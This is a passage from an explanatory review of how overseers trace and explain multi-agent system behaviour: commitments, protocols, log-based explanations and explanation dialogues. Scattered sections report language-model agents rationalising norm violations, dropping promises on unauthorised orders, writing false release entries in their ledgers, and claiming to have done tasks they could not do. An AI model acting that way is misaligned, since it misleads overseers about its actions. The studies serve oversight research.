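- Is the proposed violation as small as possible?
- Is there a permitted action with the same result?

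If the score is below the agent's threshold, its instructions require it to comply, however much it would gain by violating the norm. In one illustration, an agent ignores a traffic rule during a fire, when the score is 78. The next day there is no fire, the score at the same junction is 18, and the agent obeys. The rule is the same on both days, so the fire's effect on the score explains the change in behaviour.

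Each agent's threshold comes from its description, and a cautious character gets a higher one. Two agents could therefore face the same fire, give the same score and still act differently. Yehia and colleagues report that when they removed the legitimacy check, failures like those of ordinary language-model agents returned, which is some evidence that the check affects behaviour. But the scores are a language model's estimates, so a violation that the agent rates as legitimate may look unreasonable to anyone else.

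### The duty to give an account

An overseer may have trouble finding these reasons, since they are all inside the agent or in its immediate surroundings, but an organisation can require the agent to supply them. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, describe accountability as a relationship between two agents. The account-taker is entitled to ask about a process under agreed conditions, and the account-giver has a duty to answer. An agent accepts this duty when it joins the organisation. It must also have control over the process and be aware of the situation, since otherwise it would have nothing useful to report. Control can be indirect, as when the agent can get the information from others who owe it an account.

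Baldoni and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cash machine run by two agents. The user agent deals with the customer, and the parser agent turns the text the customer types into a number. When a customer types "one hundred" instead of "100", the user agent passes this on and the parser fails. The parser can report only that it found a letter at the start of the text, because it does not know who typed the text or what the number is for. The report is correct, but the parser cannot use it to solve the problem, so it sends the report to the user agent, which knows that the text came from a customer. The user agent can work out what happened and ask the customer for digits. If customers often type words, it can bring in another agent that understands numbers written as words.

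When company E becomes bricklayer in the house-building project, it could accept a similar duty to Giacomo's agent. Suppose the company reports on 20 February that the tiles have not arrived, but does not know why. Giacomo's agent knows that Giacomo changed the order a week earlier, so explaining the delay requires information from both. Baldoni and colleagues add that a violation is not always bad, because the violator's account may reveal a fault in the system. If every bricklayer reports that four days are too few, Giacomo can change the deadline. Their argument rests on such examples, and they do not measure whether agents with these duties give better explanations.

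The duty to report also does not guarantee an honest report. An account in this sense should state what happened and what the agent knew, so that the account-taker can act on it. A justification made up afterwards may rest on reasons that did not influence the action. Company E might claim that it waited for the concrete underneath to dry. Even if the concrete was wet and waiting was sensible, the company could still have been late because it took the other job for 600 euros.

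It helps if the agent records its reasons when it decides. In PAVE, the agent stores a written justification with each decision to comply or violate, and can refer to it later. This rules out a story invented after someone complains. However, the language model produces the decision and the justification in the same step, so the justification may still be a rationalisation of a choice that depended on something else. An early record is more useful for showing that a later explanation is false. If company E accepted the other job on 16 February and first checked the concrete on 22 February, the wet concrete cannot have been its reason for putting off the floors.

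## How messages and commitments link one agent's change to another's action

An agent may also change what it is doing because of a message from another agent. Suppose company E begins the floors on 16 February and stops the next day. The log has one new entry, a message from Giacomo's agent to company E that reads "The floors can wait." The overseer knows that the message arrived just before the change, but not what it did. It may have released the company from the job, moved the deadline, or passed on Giacomo's view that nothing is urgent. Company E was entitled to stop if the message was a release, but if it was only a remark, the company has abandoned work it still owes. The overseer can't tell which from a log that records only the sender, receiver, time and words, because these are the same in either case.

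### Meaning as the sender's state of mind

Early designers labelled each message with the kind of act it performs. Philosophers of language such as J. L. Austin had pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising or ordering, and the designers turned these acts into message types called performatives. Kampik and colleagues trace this approach to KQML, a language from a US defence research programme, and then to the standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) that replaced it. With a performative, the log entry would begin with "inform" or "request", which removes some of the doubt.

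FIPA defined the labels in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. Roughly, an agent may *inform* another agent that *p* only if it believes *p*, does not think the receiver already has a view on *p*, and intends the receiver to believe *p*. Suppose the site contractor informs company E that the site is ready, but the company arrives to find the ground under water. By FIPA's definition, the contractor used the message correctly if it was mistaken and incorrectly if it was lying. The overseer cannot tell which by inspecting the ground, because the answer depends on what the contractor believed.

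If the contractor is a BDI agent and the overseer can inspect its program, the overseer can read the belief directly. In an open system, the companies' agents come from different developers, and some will have no explicit list of beliefs. For this reason, Singh (1999) argued in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that nobody can determine such agents' beliefs and intentions in a uniform way. FIPA's definition also rules out some ordinary exchanges. For example, Giacomo's agent could not close a negotiation by repeating the agreed price, because it would think that company E already knew the price.

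In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013), Chopra, Artikis and seven colleagues disagreed about a good deal, but they agreed that FIPA's definitions do not suit open systems and that the meaning of messages in those systems has to rest on social relations between agents rather than on mental states.

### Commitments

The social relation they considered most useful is the commitment, which has four parts:

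C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

In a commitment, a debtor owes a creditor a result if a condition comes to hold. As Chopra and colleagues define commitments, agents can create or change them only by communicating, so anyone who can read the messages can work out who owes what. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) compares two meanings a promise could have. If it means that the sender intends to do the task, an observer has to look inside the sender to verify it, but if it means that the sender is now committed to the task, the observer needs only the message.

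Singh developed the theory during the 1990s, and in 2002 he and Pınar Yolum used it to specify protocols by what each message does to the agents' commitments. A commitment can go through these states:

- **Created:** a message has brought the commitment into existence.
- **Detached:** the condition has become true, so the debtor now owes the result outright.
- **Discharged:** the debtor has brought about the result in time.
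- **Violated:** the commitment was detached, but the deadline passed without the result.
- **Expired:** the condition did not become true in time, so nothing is owed.
- **Cancelled or released:** the debtor has withdrawn, or the creditor has let the debtor off.

*Tosca* (2017) describes how a program can infer most of these states from messages and deadlines. In its example, a merchant's quote creates a commitment to a customer. A payment within ten time units of the quote detaches the commitment. The merchant then discharges it by shipping the goods within five units of the payment, and otherwise violates it.

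A contract between Giacomo's agent and company E could follow the same pattern. In this invented version there are two commitments:

C(company E, Giacomo's agent, contract awarded and site ready, floors laid by 20 February)

C(Giacomo's agent, company E, floors laid by 20 February, 2,000 euros paid within five days)

| Date | Event | Commitment to lay the floors | Commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
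| 2 February | Company E bids 2,000 euros | Created | None yet |
| 4 February | Giacomo's agent sends company E the contract | Waiting for the site | Created |
| 16 February | The site contractor reports that the site is ready | Detached | Waiting for the floors |
| 19 February | Company E reports that the floors are finished | Discharged | Detached |
| 21 February | Giacomo's agent pays | Over | Discharged |

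The bid goes to the auction artefact rather than to an agent, but it has the effect of a message if the auction's rules count it as an offer.

The table lists an event next to each change of duty, and often another agent caused that event. Company E owed the floors outright from 16 February because of a report by the site contractor, which is a party to neither commitment. If Giacomo's agent has made no payments for weeks and then transfers 2,000 euros, the overseer can trace the payment to company E's report of 19 February.

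The bricklayer's norm also requires company E to lay the floors, but a commitment specifies the creditor, the agent to whom the company owes them. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes the creditor as having an expectation that the debtor knows about. Identifying the creditor helps explain the effect of the message "The floors can wait." Giacomo's agent is the creditor, so it can release company E if the contract's rules count those words as a release. If the painter sent the same message, company E would still owe the floors.

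The wording of the condition also affects who is responsible for a delay. If the site contractor finishes only on 21 February, company E has violated nothing, because its commitment was never detached. If the company had promised the floors by 20 February without mentioning the site, it would be in violation, even though the contractor caused the delay. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) therefore advises an agent to check, before it commits, that its own actions and other agents' commitments to it are enough to achieve the result. The paper also points out that a condition does not determine the order of the actions. Company E could lay the floors on unprepared ground and still bring about the promised result, unless the designer adds a rule that the site must be prepared first.

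An overseer may want to detect a likely violation before the deadline. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) proposes monitoring a debtor's actions to detect when they no longer fit a plan for achieving the promised result. If company E drives its tools to another site on 17 February, this could alert the overseer three days early.

The table lists commitments on the assumption that both agents saw the same events in the same order. But messages take time to arrive, and Chopra and colleagues warn that a customer may infer from the messages it has seen that a merchant is committed to it, while the merchant infers that it is not. Suppose company E withdraws its bid on 4 February just as Giacomo's agent sends the contract. Each sends its message before receiving the other's, so each records its own as coming first. An overseer who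 had only the record from Giacomo's agent would conclude that company E broke its commitment.

### Judging an agent by its own record

A protocol can avoid depending on a shared order of events if it constrains what an agent must know before it sends a message. Singh introduced a language for such protocols in 2011, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, use it for a purchase. Adapted to the building project, with company E ordering from a supplier, the protocol has three messages:

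| Message | Sender | Information it needs | Information it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Company E | None | Order number, item |
| Quote | Supplier | Order number, item | Price |
| Purchase | Company E | Order number, item, price | Outcome |

Instead of buying, company E can send a rejection, which needs the order number and the price and also adds the outcome. The order number is the key, which means that it identifies one run of the protocol and that every other piece of information can have only one value within that run.

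Agent *a* may send message *m* in the run with key *k* if

needs(*m*) ⊆ known(*a*, *k*) and adds(*m*) ∩ known(*a*, *k*) = ∅

where known(*a*, *k*) is the information in the messages with key *k* that *a* itself has sent or received. In words, the agent must already have everything the message needs, with the same values, and nothing that the message is supposed to add. Company E cannot send both a purchase and a rejection for order 10, since either one fixes the outcome. The rule mentions only *a*'s own record, so an overseer can check an agent's compliance without a central log or a common clock.

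Suppose company E normally buys within an hour of a quote but does nothing about order 10. Its record contains a request for tiles and a quote for carpet, both with that number. The order now has two values for the item, and company E cannot properly accept. The supplier's record shows where the fault lies:

| Supplier's record for order 10 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Received a request for tiles, sent a quote for carpet | The supplier broke the protocol by changing the item |
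| Received no request, sent a quote for carpet | The supplier broke the protocol by quoting for an item it did not know |
| Received a request for carpet, sent a quote for carpet | The supplier complied, so something altered the request on the way or one of the records is false |

If the supplier had sent its carpet quote as order 11, the quote would not clash with the tiles, but it would still be improper unless company E had also sent a request numbered 11.

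Christie and colleagues built Kiko, a programming model that applies these checks automatically. A component called the adapter offers the agent only the messages it may send at that point, and checks the agent's choices before sending them. They prove that agents built this way comply with the protocol. If a programming error makes company E choose both the purchase and the rejection, the adapter discards the attempt and sends neither. Company E's message history then doesn't show why it sent nothing, which is a small drawback for an overseer.

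The approach also deals sensibly with messages that cross. In one extension, the supplier may withdraw a quote, and company E may buy only if it has not received a withdrawal. If the purchase and the withdrawal cross, both agents have complied, so the overseer has no violation to look for. But the protocol as written does not settle whether the sale stands, so the parties would need a further rule.

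Knowing that agents complied with a BSPL protocol tells us little about what they then owe each other. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) notes that the language does not separate information that carries a message's meaning from information that only coordinates the agents. In the purchase protocol, the outcome mainly stops company E from sending both replies, and nothing states that a purchase commits the company to pay. *Tosca* defines commitments on top of such a protocol, so the overseer can check both whether a message was allowed and whose duty it changed.

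### Reasons, the environment and free text

Even with both layers, an overseer can tell which replies company E was allowed to send but not why it chose the one it sent. In Christie and colleagues' code, the buyer accepts any price below 20 and rejects the rest. No message contains this threshold. If the programmer lowered it to 15, the buyer would start rejecting offers it used to accept, but the protocol and commitments would stay the same. Chopra and colleagues include a complaint by one of the nine, Jamal Bentahar, that many proposals specify protocols but few address how agents decide what to send. Two others, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, doubted that commitments alone can define what messages mean.

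A message log also omits influence through shared artefacts, such as the bidding in Giacomo's auctions, and anything agents exchange through unrecorded channels.

A protocol checker doesn't interpret the text inside a message either. Christie and colleagues' buyer fills in the outcome of a successful purchase with the word "cool", but the checker would have accepted any other text. A supplier could write "tiles, and we will forget your late payment if you recommend us" in the field for the item, and the messages would comply as long as that exact text appeared throughout order 10. If company E then started recommending the supplier, someone would have to read that field in the log to find the reason.

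### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models mostly talk to each other in free text, which can leave it unclear what one agent is asking another to do. In an example from *Agentifying Agentic AI*, a user wants to avoid a visitor and has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The user wants the host's agent to look up the time, but it may instead ask the visitor and give the user's question as the reason. Older agent languages have separate requests for these two actions, whereas the English sentence allows both. Dignum and Dignum suggest that formal semantics or a restricted layer of communication could make such exchanges easier to trace, but they do not test this.

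*GenCoord* (2026) keeps the free text and adds a restricted layer of markers for making commitments. Two language-model agents discuss in ordinary language how to divide their tasks. To make a binding proposal, one agent puts the two task lists inside a special marker, and the other accepts with a second marker that refers to the proposal. An overseer can therefore find the exact terms the agents agreed on without interpreting the whole conversation.

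Explicit markers are little help if the agents don't track who can change an agreement. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed a language-model assistant in a simulated company chat. A team member asks for something, such as a room booking once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it, but someone later cancels. Under the rule they adopt, the release counts only if it comes from the person who received the promise, someone that person named, or someone the operator's policy authorises, regardless of seniority.

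When the instructions contained no policy on cancellations, gpt-6.1-sol dropped its promise in 83% of runs after a colleague with no right to release it told it directly not to do the task. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, tended to make the opposite mistake, carrying out the task in 69% of runs after the person it had made the promise to cancelled. Its transcripts show it acknowledging the cancellation, then doing the task anyway a few turns later. An overseer would need to treat these errors differently, since the first model followed the wrong person and the second lost track of which commitments still applied.

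Wei and colleagues also had five of the six models keep a ledger of their promises, which nearly eliminated the second error in four of them. But without the policy, the ledgers recorded an invalid cancellation as a genuine release in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs. Adding a paragraph on who may release a promise reduced this to 0% for gpt-6-luna, but only to 68% for Llama-3.1-8B. A false entry such as "Released by Bob" is still useful to an overseer because it is good evidence of why the assistant stopped, while the messages show that Bob had no right to release the promise. The overseer should therefore work out the commitments from the messages and compare them with the agent's ledger. The chats were scripted and the promises were to people, so agents that make promises to each other may behave differently.

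Some promises fail because the agent could never have kept them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" on models that could not act after the conversation ended. When the instructions did not mention this limit, four open-weight models made an impossible promise or claimed to have done the task in 45.9% of responses. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, though it also judged the responses. If no reminder arrives, the agent may not have changed overnight, so the overseer should check which tools the agent had when it made the promise.

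*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether commitments help to trace a failure. In the system it describes, an agent that delegates a task opens a record of the required result, the conditions and the permissions. The other agent has no obligation until it accepts the task. The delegating agent must then monitor the work and intervene if the work fails, and it remains bound by any commitment of its own that depends on the task. Links between the records show which commitments support which, so an overseer could in principle follow a failure down the chain.

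Nguyen and colleagues applied the monitoring part of this system to Who&When, a collection of failed runs by language-model teams where the task is to find the agent and the error responsible. Scores run from 0 to 100 and average the results for the agent, the error and both together. GPT-5.4 scored 34.96 with the mechanism, and the best model without it, o3, scored 25.13. However, GPT-5.4 is the newer model, and they give no score for it without the mechanism. The comparison between two smaller models is more encouraging, because Qwen3-4B scored 24.28 with the mechanism while the larger Qwen3-8B scored 14.84 without it, although the second figure comes from another team's paper.

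The runs in Who&When also come from teams that did not use this system, so the monitor had no commitment records. The scores may show that a model finds faults better when its instructions make it responsible for the work, but they don't show that the records help. To test whether they do, researchers could give one model the same failed runs twice, once with the commitment records and once with only the messages.

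## Turning an execution log into an explanation

A run of the house-building system can produce thousands of log entries, including bids, messages and every step of an agent's reasoning. Only a few help explain why company E started on the floors this morning. A program that explains such actions has to find those entries and put them into words the overseer understands.

In *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to turn an execution log into an explanation for individual BDI agents. Their 2025 paper, *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, defined the method formally and described a prototype. Yan and colleagues (2026), who discuss the house-building case, extend the method to the organisation, the environment and the interaction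 between agents.

### Events, sentences and levels

A logging component records events automatically while the agents run, so programmers do not have to decide in advance what to log. The program turns each event into a sentence by filling in a template. For example, "Role [role name] adopted by [agent name]" becomes "Role bricklayer adopted by company E". The sentences form a narrative in chronological order. An overseer reads the narrative, picks an event and asks why it happened. The answer consists of earlier events from the narrative.

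An explanation function, ρ, takes an event *e* and returns the set ρ(*e*) of earlier events that explain it. The overseer can then ask about each of those events in turn, until they reach one for which ρ returns the empty set, such as a sensor reading or a goal the programmer gave the agent at the start.

Different listeners need different words, so Yan and colleagues build a narrative at each of three levels. Their main example is a robot that fetches beer for its owner, up to a daily limit of ten:

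| Level | Listener | Vocabulary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | The programming language and platform | External action get(beer) triggered |
| Design | Designer | Beliefs, goals and intentions | New goal has(owner, beer) adopted from the agent owner |
| Domain | End user | The purpose of the system | The robot delivered the beer to the owner |

A mapping function, *b*, links each higher-level event to the events one level below that it summarises. For example, "Plan selected" followed by "Intention created" at the implementation level becomes "New intention" at the design level. Other events may come in between, but the order matters, and the higher-level event appears only when the last event of the pattern has occurred. Every higher-level event must correspond to at least one event below it, so the program cannot add an event to the explanation that has no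 basis in the log.

The 2026 extension needs the mapping function to distinguish organisational actions from other actions. JaCaMo implements groups, schemes and norms as special artefacts, so adopting a role and bidding in an auction both appear in the raw log as an agent performing an operation on an artefact. The mapping function uses the names of the artefact and the operation to tell them apart. At the design level, it keeps a bid as an operation but maps role adoption to its own type of event.

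Explanations at different levels should also agree. Yan and colleagues express this as a rule, where *e* and *e′* are events at one level, and *d* and *d′* are events at the level below:

*e′* ∈ ρ(*e*) and *d* ∈ *b*(*e*) and *d′* ∈ *b*(*e′*) → *d′* ∈ ρ(*d*)

If one event explains another for the designer, then for the developer, the lower-level events behind the first should explain the lower-level events behind the second.

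The example functions in the 2025 paper do not fully satisfy this rule. At the design level, a new intention explains an action, and a new goal explains the intention. The intention also depends partly on which plan the agent selected. But the implementation-level function links each event directly to the most recent goal behind the same intention, so the developer's explanation leaves out the selected plan. Both explanations are true, and Yan and colleagues offer this function only as a simple example.

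The missing plan can still matter, as one of their test cases shows. They introduced a fault that stopped the robot from updating its beliefs after a beer delivery, so it ordered five more bottles although the fridge was full. The goal that the owner should have a beer explains the order, but it would equally explain fetching a bottle from the fridge. The useful entry is the plan selection, because the robot chose the plan whose condition was that no beer was available. A developer can find this entry by reading the narrative, but the explanation function would not lead them to it.

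### From the bid to the floors

For company E, the chain from the auction to the work looks like this:

bid → contract → role → mission → active duty → goal → intention → action

The site contractor's work joins the chain at the active duty. The table shows each step at the three levels. The developer's column mostly follows the templates and names in Yan and colleagues' paper. The end user's column is invented because the paper gives only a few examples at the domain level.

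| Step | Developer | Designer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid | Operation `bid` executed with 2000 in `auction_for_lay_floors` | Company E bid in the floors auction | Company E offered to lay the floors for 2,000 euros |
| Contract | `Giacomo` sent `companyE` the message `contract(lay_floors, "hsh_group")` | Giacomo's agent communicated the contract to company E | Giacomo hired company E |
| Role | Operation for adopting `bricklayer` executed in the group board | Company E adopted the role of bricklayer | Company E joined the project |
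| Mission | Operation for committing to the mission executed in the scheme board | Company E committed to the floor-laying mission | Company E confirmed that it would do the work |
| Site | Operation for achieving `site_prepared` executed in the scheme board | The site contractor achieved the goal of preparing the site | The site became ready |
| Duty | Signal for an active obligation to achieve `floors_laid` sent to `companyE` | The floor-laying norm became active for company E | It was company E's turn |
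| Action | Goal `floors_laid` created, plan selected, action `layFloors` triggered | Company E adopted the goal and formed an intention to lay the floors | Company E started on the floors |

The 2025 method covers only the end of this chain, tracing the action to an intention and the intention to a goal. Its sentence about the goal can also include the goal's immediate source, such as a message. The 2026 extension adds earlier links. The winning bid explains the contract message, and winning the auction counts as taking the role of bricklayer.

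A program could combine these events into three answers:

- **For the developer:** `companyE` triggered `layFloors` because it had selected the plan for `floors_laid`. It created that goal after the normative board signalled an active obligation. The obligation became active when the scheme board recorded `site_prepared` as achieved, and `companyE` had already committed to the mission.
- **For the designer:** Company E formed the intention to lay the floors because its norm as bricklayer became active. It had taken the role after winning the auction, and this morning the site contractor achieved the goal that had to come first.
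- **For Giacomo:** Company E started today because the site is ready. It has the job because it made the lowest offer.

Each answer suits its listener, but the shorter ones omit some of the places where a fault could be. Yan and colleagues want every level to make sense without the others, so Giacomo never has to hear about obligations or plans. This works as long as the software's records are accurate. When the robot ordered too much beer, the explanation under their domain-level rules would be that no beer was available. The robot believed this, but it was false. Similarly, "the site is ready" could mean only that the site contractor had reported it as ready. An explanation for end users should therefore distinguish what was true from what the agent believed, especially when the two might differ.

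The rule for summarising events also affects what a designer can ask during the work. At the design level, "Action executed" appears in the narrative only after the action has finished. If laying the floors is a single action that takes four days, it won't appear until the fourth day. A designer who wants to know on the first day why company E is laying floors would have to ask about the intention instead.

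### Choosing the event that explains

The designer determines how events are linked by choosing the explanation function; the program doesn't discover the links itself. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the explanations depends on this choice. They deliberately leave the definition of a cause open, and in the 2026 paper they present several possible functions that would give different answers to the same question.

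Suppose the designer asks why the floor-laying norm became active for company E this morning. One function links every event in a scheme to the scheme's creation, so its answer would be that somebody created the scheme for building the house. This is true, since the norm wouldn't exist without the scheme. But the scheme had existed for days, so its creation doesn't explain why the norm became active this morning. The function would also give the same answer for every other norm in the scheme.

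Another of their examples explains the signal about company E's obligation by the company's bid. This is more specific, but the bid also took place long before this morning. The possible answers compare as follows:

| Event given as the explanation | Already true yesterday? | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody created the building scheme | Yes | Why there is a floor-laying norm at all |
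| Company E bid in the floors auction | Yes | Why the duty is company E's rather than company A's |
| The site contractor finished | No | Why the norm became active today rather than yesterday |

All three events contributed, but an explanation function that always returns the same kind of event can answer only one of these questions.

A third function explains an event by citing the previous event from the same artefact. In Yan and colleagues' example, adding a role comes after creating a scheme, so the function cites the scheme's creation to explain the new role, although nothing in the example shows that one depended on the other.

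This can mislead, for example in an auction where company A bids 2,200 euros for the floors and company E then bids 2,000. The function would explain company E's bid by company A's because company A's came first. That explanation is right if company E's program always undercuts the best bid by 200 euros, but wrong if it always bids 2,000 euros, since it would then have made the same bid without company A. The log is the same in both cases. The condition and content of company E's bidding plan would help to tell them apart, and a rerun without company A's bid would provide stronger evidence.

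For norms, a designer could do better by automating the comparison of organisational states before and after a change. The function would return the event that made the norm's last missing condition true:

ρ(norm activated) = {the latest event that changed one of the norm's conditions from false to true}

For company E, this gives the site contractor's report. If the overseer asks why company E in particular was given the duty, the program can go back to the events that made the other conditions true, such as the company's commitment to the mission and its adoption of the role. This function relies on how the platform works rather than on the order of the entries. It would still miss a cause that the specification does not mention, such as a phone call from Giacomo that made the site contractor hurry.

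A link between events is not enough to explain why something did *not* happen, and the 2025 prototype cannot answer such questions. For example, to explain why the bricklayer's norm was still inactive the day before, a program has to check which of the norm's conditions were false then. An inactive norm may leave no entry in the log, and an unfinished site leaves none, so the program needs the organisational specification and state as well as the log.

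Failures are similarly hard to explain from the agent's log. In another test, Yan and colleagues removed the step in which the robot opens the fridge. The narrative then showed that the robot had failed to take a beer and had therefore given up its goal. It did not show that the fridge was closed, because the prototype records the agent and not its environment. The 2026 extension adds an event for a failed operation that can include the reason. This would help only if the fridge's programmer supplied a reason such as "door closed".

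### Putting several logs in order

In the 2025 prototype, overseers who want to see how agents influenced one another have to line up the agents' narratives by hand. A program that does this automatically has to handle agents on different machines whose clocks may disagree. An explanation function that considers only events with earlier timestamps can then miss the real cause, because the cause may be stamped later than its effect.

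Suppose that at 9:00 the organisation's machine sends company E the signal about its duty. Company E's machine has a slow clock and records both the signal's arrival and the new goal at 8:56. If the program sorts all entries by time, company E appears to have adopted its goal four minutes before the duty became active. The program might then report that the company started on its own initiative, or attribute the goal to an unrelated message from 8:50.

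Yan and colleagues suggest aligning events by their recorded times and related information in the entries, but they do not work out a method. A simple one is to compare the recorded times of two messages, one in each direction. A signal cannot arrive before it leaves, so company E's clock must be at least four minutes slow. Suppose the company then sends an acknowledgement at 8:57 by its own clock, and the organisation's machine receives it at 9:02. Company E's clock is therefore at most five minutes slow. If both clocks run at the same speed, an event that company E recorded at 8:58 happened between 9:02 and 9:03 by the organisation's clock.

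The program can now place the duty before the goal, but it still can't tell whether the event at 8:58 came before or after something the organisation recorded at 9:02:30. In such cases it should report that the order is unknown, unless the entries show that one event depended on the other.

### What works and what is still a proposal

The prototype runs on saved logs after the system has stopped. A developer or designer uploads the logs to a web page, selects an agent and a level, and clicks an event to see its explanation. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the 2025 work, still leaves the domain level and the organisation to future work.

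| Part of the method | Status |
|---|---|
| Logs and explanations for single agents, for developers and designers | Built |
| Explanations for end users | Described with examples |
| Events and templates for the environment, organisation and interaction | Defined, with implementation under way |
| Answers about why something did not happen | A few written examples |
| Tests with users | None reported |

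The 2026 extension therefore shows what an explanation of company E's work might look like, but it provides no evidence yet that a program can produce such explanations reliably. Yan and colleagues wrote the examples themselves, about a system they know well, and report no evaluation.

In the first version, from 2023, the design-level sentences were in the first person, such as "I executed action [action] because of intention [intention]", but later versions use the third person. Yan and colleagues thought that the first person would make the account more vivid. It could also give an overseer the impression that the agent is explaining its own reasons, when a separate program has assembled the sentences from a log.

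### Comparing two views of a run

An overseer who reads a narrative has to know which event to ask about. Often the overseer knows only that the agent did something unexpected, and it may have been unexpected because the overseer's view of the system is wrong. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) presents a dialogue for finding where two such views differ.

They use a simple BDI language in which plans have an order of priority, and the agent executes the first one whose condition holds. A plan can change the agent's beliefs, perform an action or do both. The dialogue has two parties, normally the agent and a person. Each has its own version of the run, including the agent's plans, beliefs, perceptions and actions. Neither can see the other's version, but each statement reveals part of it.

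The dialogue goes as follows:

1. One party asks why the agent did, or did not do, something at a certain time. If the other party thinks that the question is based on a mistake about what the agent did, it can correct the mistake, which ends the dialogue. A party who hears "why not?" can also ask why the agent should have done it.
2. The party who expected or observed the action names the plan that would lead to it.
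3. The other party can accept this plan, ask why the agent would select it, or name a different plan. The dialogue ends if one party does not know the other's plan, or if the two disagree about which plan has priority.
4. To justify a plan, a party lists the beliefs in its condition and the period during which the agent held each one.
5. The other party can accept each belief, ask where it came from, or claim that the agent did not hold it.
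6. A party explains a belief, or its absence, by something the agent perceived or by an earlier plan that changed the belief. A perception ends that line of questioning. An earlier plan takes the parties back to step 3.

In one of Dennis and Oren's examples, a rover should drive to a waypoint and then to a place where it can drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and the human asks why it did not continue. Both agree that the rover had reached the waypoint and had the goal of going on. The human thinks the terrain was safe throughout, but at time 15 the rover perceived that the terrain was no longer safe. Once they find this difference, the human knows why the rover stopped.

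In another example, the human expects a robot to inspect a wall, but it inspects some barrels instead. Both inspections are due, and the human and the robot know both plans. The human believes the wall has priority, but the barrels come first in the robot's list. They agree about everything the robot perceived, so a longer account of its perceptions would not have helped.

Dennis and Oren give proof sketches for several properties:

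- **The dialogue always ends.** Each further question about a plan or belief leads to an earlier time, and the run has a beginning.
- **Its length has a limit.** With *k* plans, at most *g* beliefs in a plan's condition and *T* time steps, the number of statements grows at most in proportion to *g* × *T* × *k*.
- **It can find the source of a disagreement.** If the parties disagree about an action, there is a dialogue that ends with a plan one of them lacks, a different order of priority or a different perception. To find it, the parties should keep asking why about anything they disagree on.

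A dialogue may find only one of several disagreements, and the parties would then have to correct their versions and start again. The results also assume that both parties work out correctly what follows from their own version, which people often fail to do. A human who forgets a belief, or overlooks a plan that applies, might not reach the source of the disagreement. Dennis and Oren generated their examples with two software agents, one of which played the human.

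The dialogue has a further limit for an overseer of company E, because the signal that activates the company's duty comes from outside the agent. The dialogue treats this signal as a perception and stops there. Suppose the overseer expected company E to start tomorrow. The dialogue would reveal that company E had received a signal today that was missing from the overseer's version, but not why the organisation had sent it. To find out, the overseer would have to turn to the organisation's log, where the 2026 extension could trace the signal to the prepared site. Nobody seems to have combined the two methods yet, but they fit together well, because an overseer could use the dialogue to find the surprising event and the organisation's log to explain it.

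Dennis and Oren also assume that the agent's plans stay the same during a run. If company E's developers replaced the agent's plans halfway through the project, both parties would need to record when this happened before they could find the cause of a change in behaviour.

### What listeners prefer

Even a correct explanation can be too long or leave out what a listener cares about. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, surveyed people about explanations from an imaginary phone assistant called SAM. The participants were asked to imagine that they usually walk or cycle home, but SAM has just bought them a bus ticket without asking. They then saw five explanations in random order, made from four kinds of element:

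- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, but money was.
- **Values:** the bus is faster than walking, and SAM believes that speed matters most to the user.
- **Desires:** SAM wants to let the user catch the bus.
- **Links:** SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus.

Winikoff and Sidorenko recruited participants through lectures at a business school in New Zealand, emails to students at other institutions and social media. Participants rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each of five explanations was on a scale from 1 to 7, and then ranked them. The analysis of trust included 74 participants.

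| Elements in the explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and values | Most preferred |
| All four elements | Middle |
| Values only | Middle |
| Beliefs only | Least preferred |
| Beliefs and desires | Least preferred |

Including values had by far the largest effect, multiplying the odds that a participant would prefer an explanation by about 11. Beliefs multiplied the odds by about 2.3 and desires by about 1.7, while links reduced them to roughly a third. However, only the longest explanation contained a link, so participants may have disliked its length rather than the link.

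Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single element, which some earlier researchers had used, are too short. The result supports adding beliefs to values, because the combination did better than values alone. But values alone also did better than the longer explanation with beliefs and desires, so an explanation's content seems to matter more than how many elements it has.

This is awkward for explanations based on roles and norms. The chain from company E's bid to its work consists largely of links, where each step makes the next one possible, and contains no values. An explanation for Giacomo might be better if it added that the order of the work protects the new floors from damage. Such a value usually comes from the designer's reasons for the rules, so it will not be in the log unless somebody has written it down. The program should also make clear whose value it is,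 because protecting the floors may be the reason for the rule even if company E follows it only to get paid.

The survey measured which explanations people liked, not whether they understood SAM better afterwards. All five explanations belonged to the same invented scenario, so participants could not have noticed a false one. Citing an attractive value could make an incorrect explanation more convincing. The study found a moderate correlation of 0.46 between trust in SAM and general trust in technology. Winikoff and Sidorenko take this to mean that general trust influences trust in SAM without determining it. They infer the direction of influence from having asked about general trust first, but they describe the survey as asking those questions after the ones about SAM.

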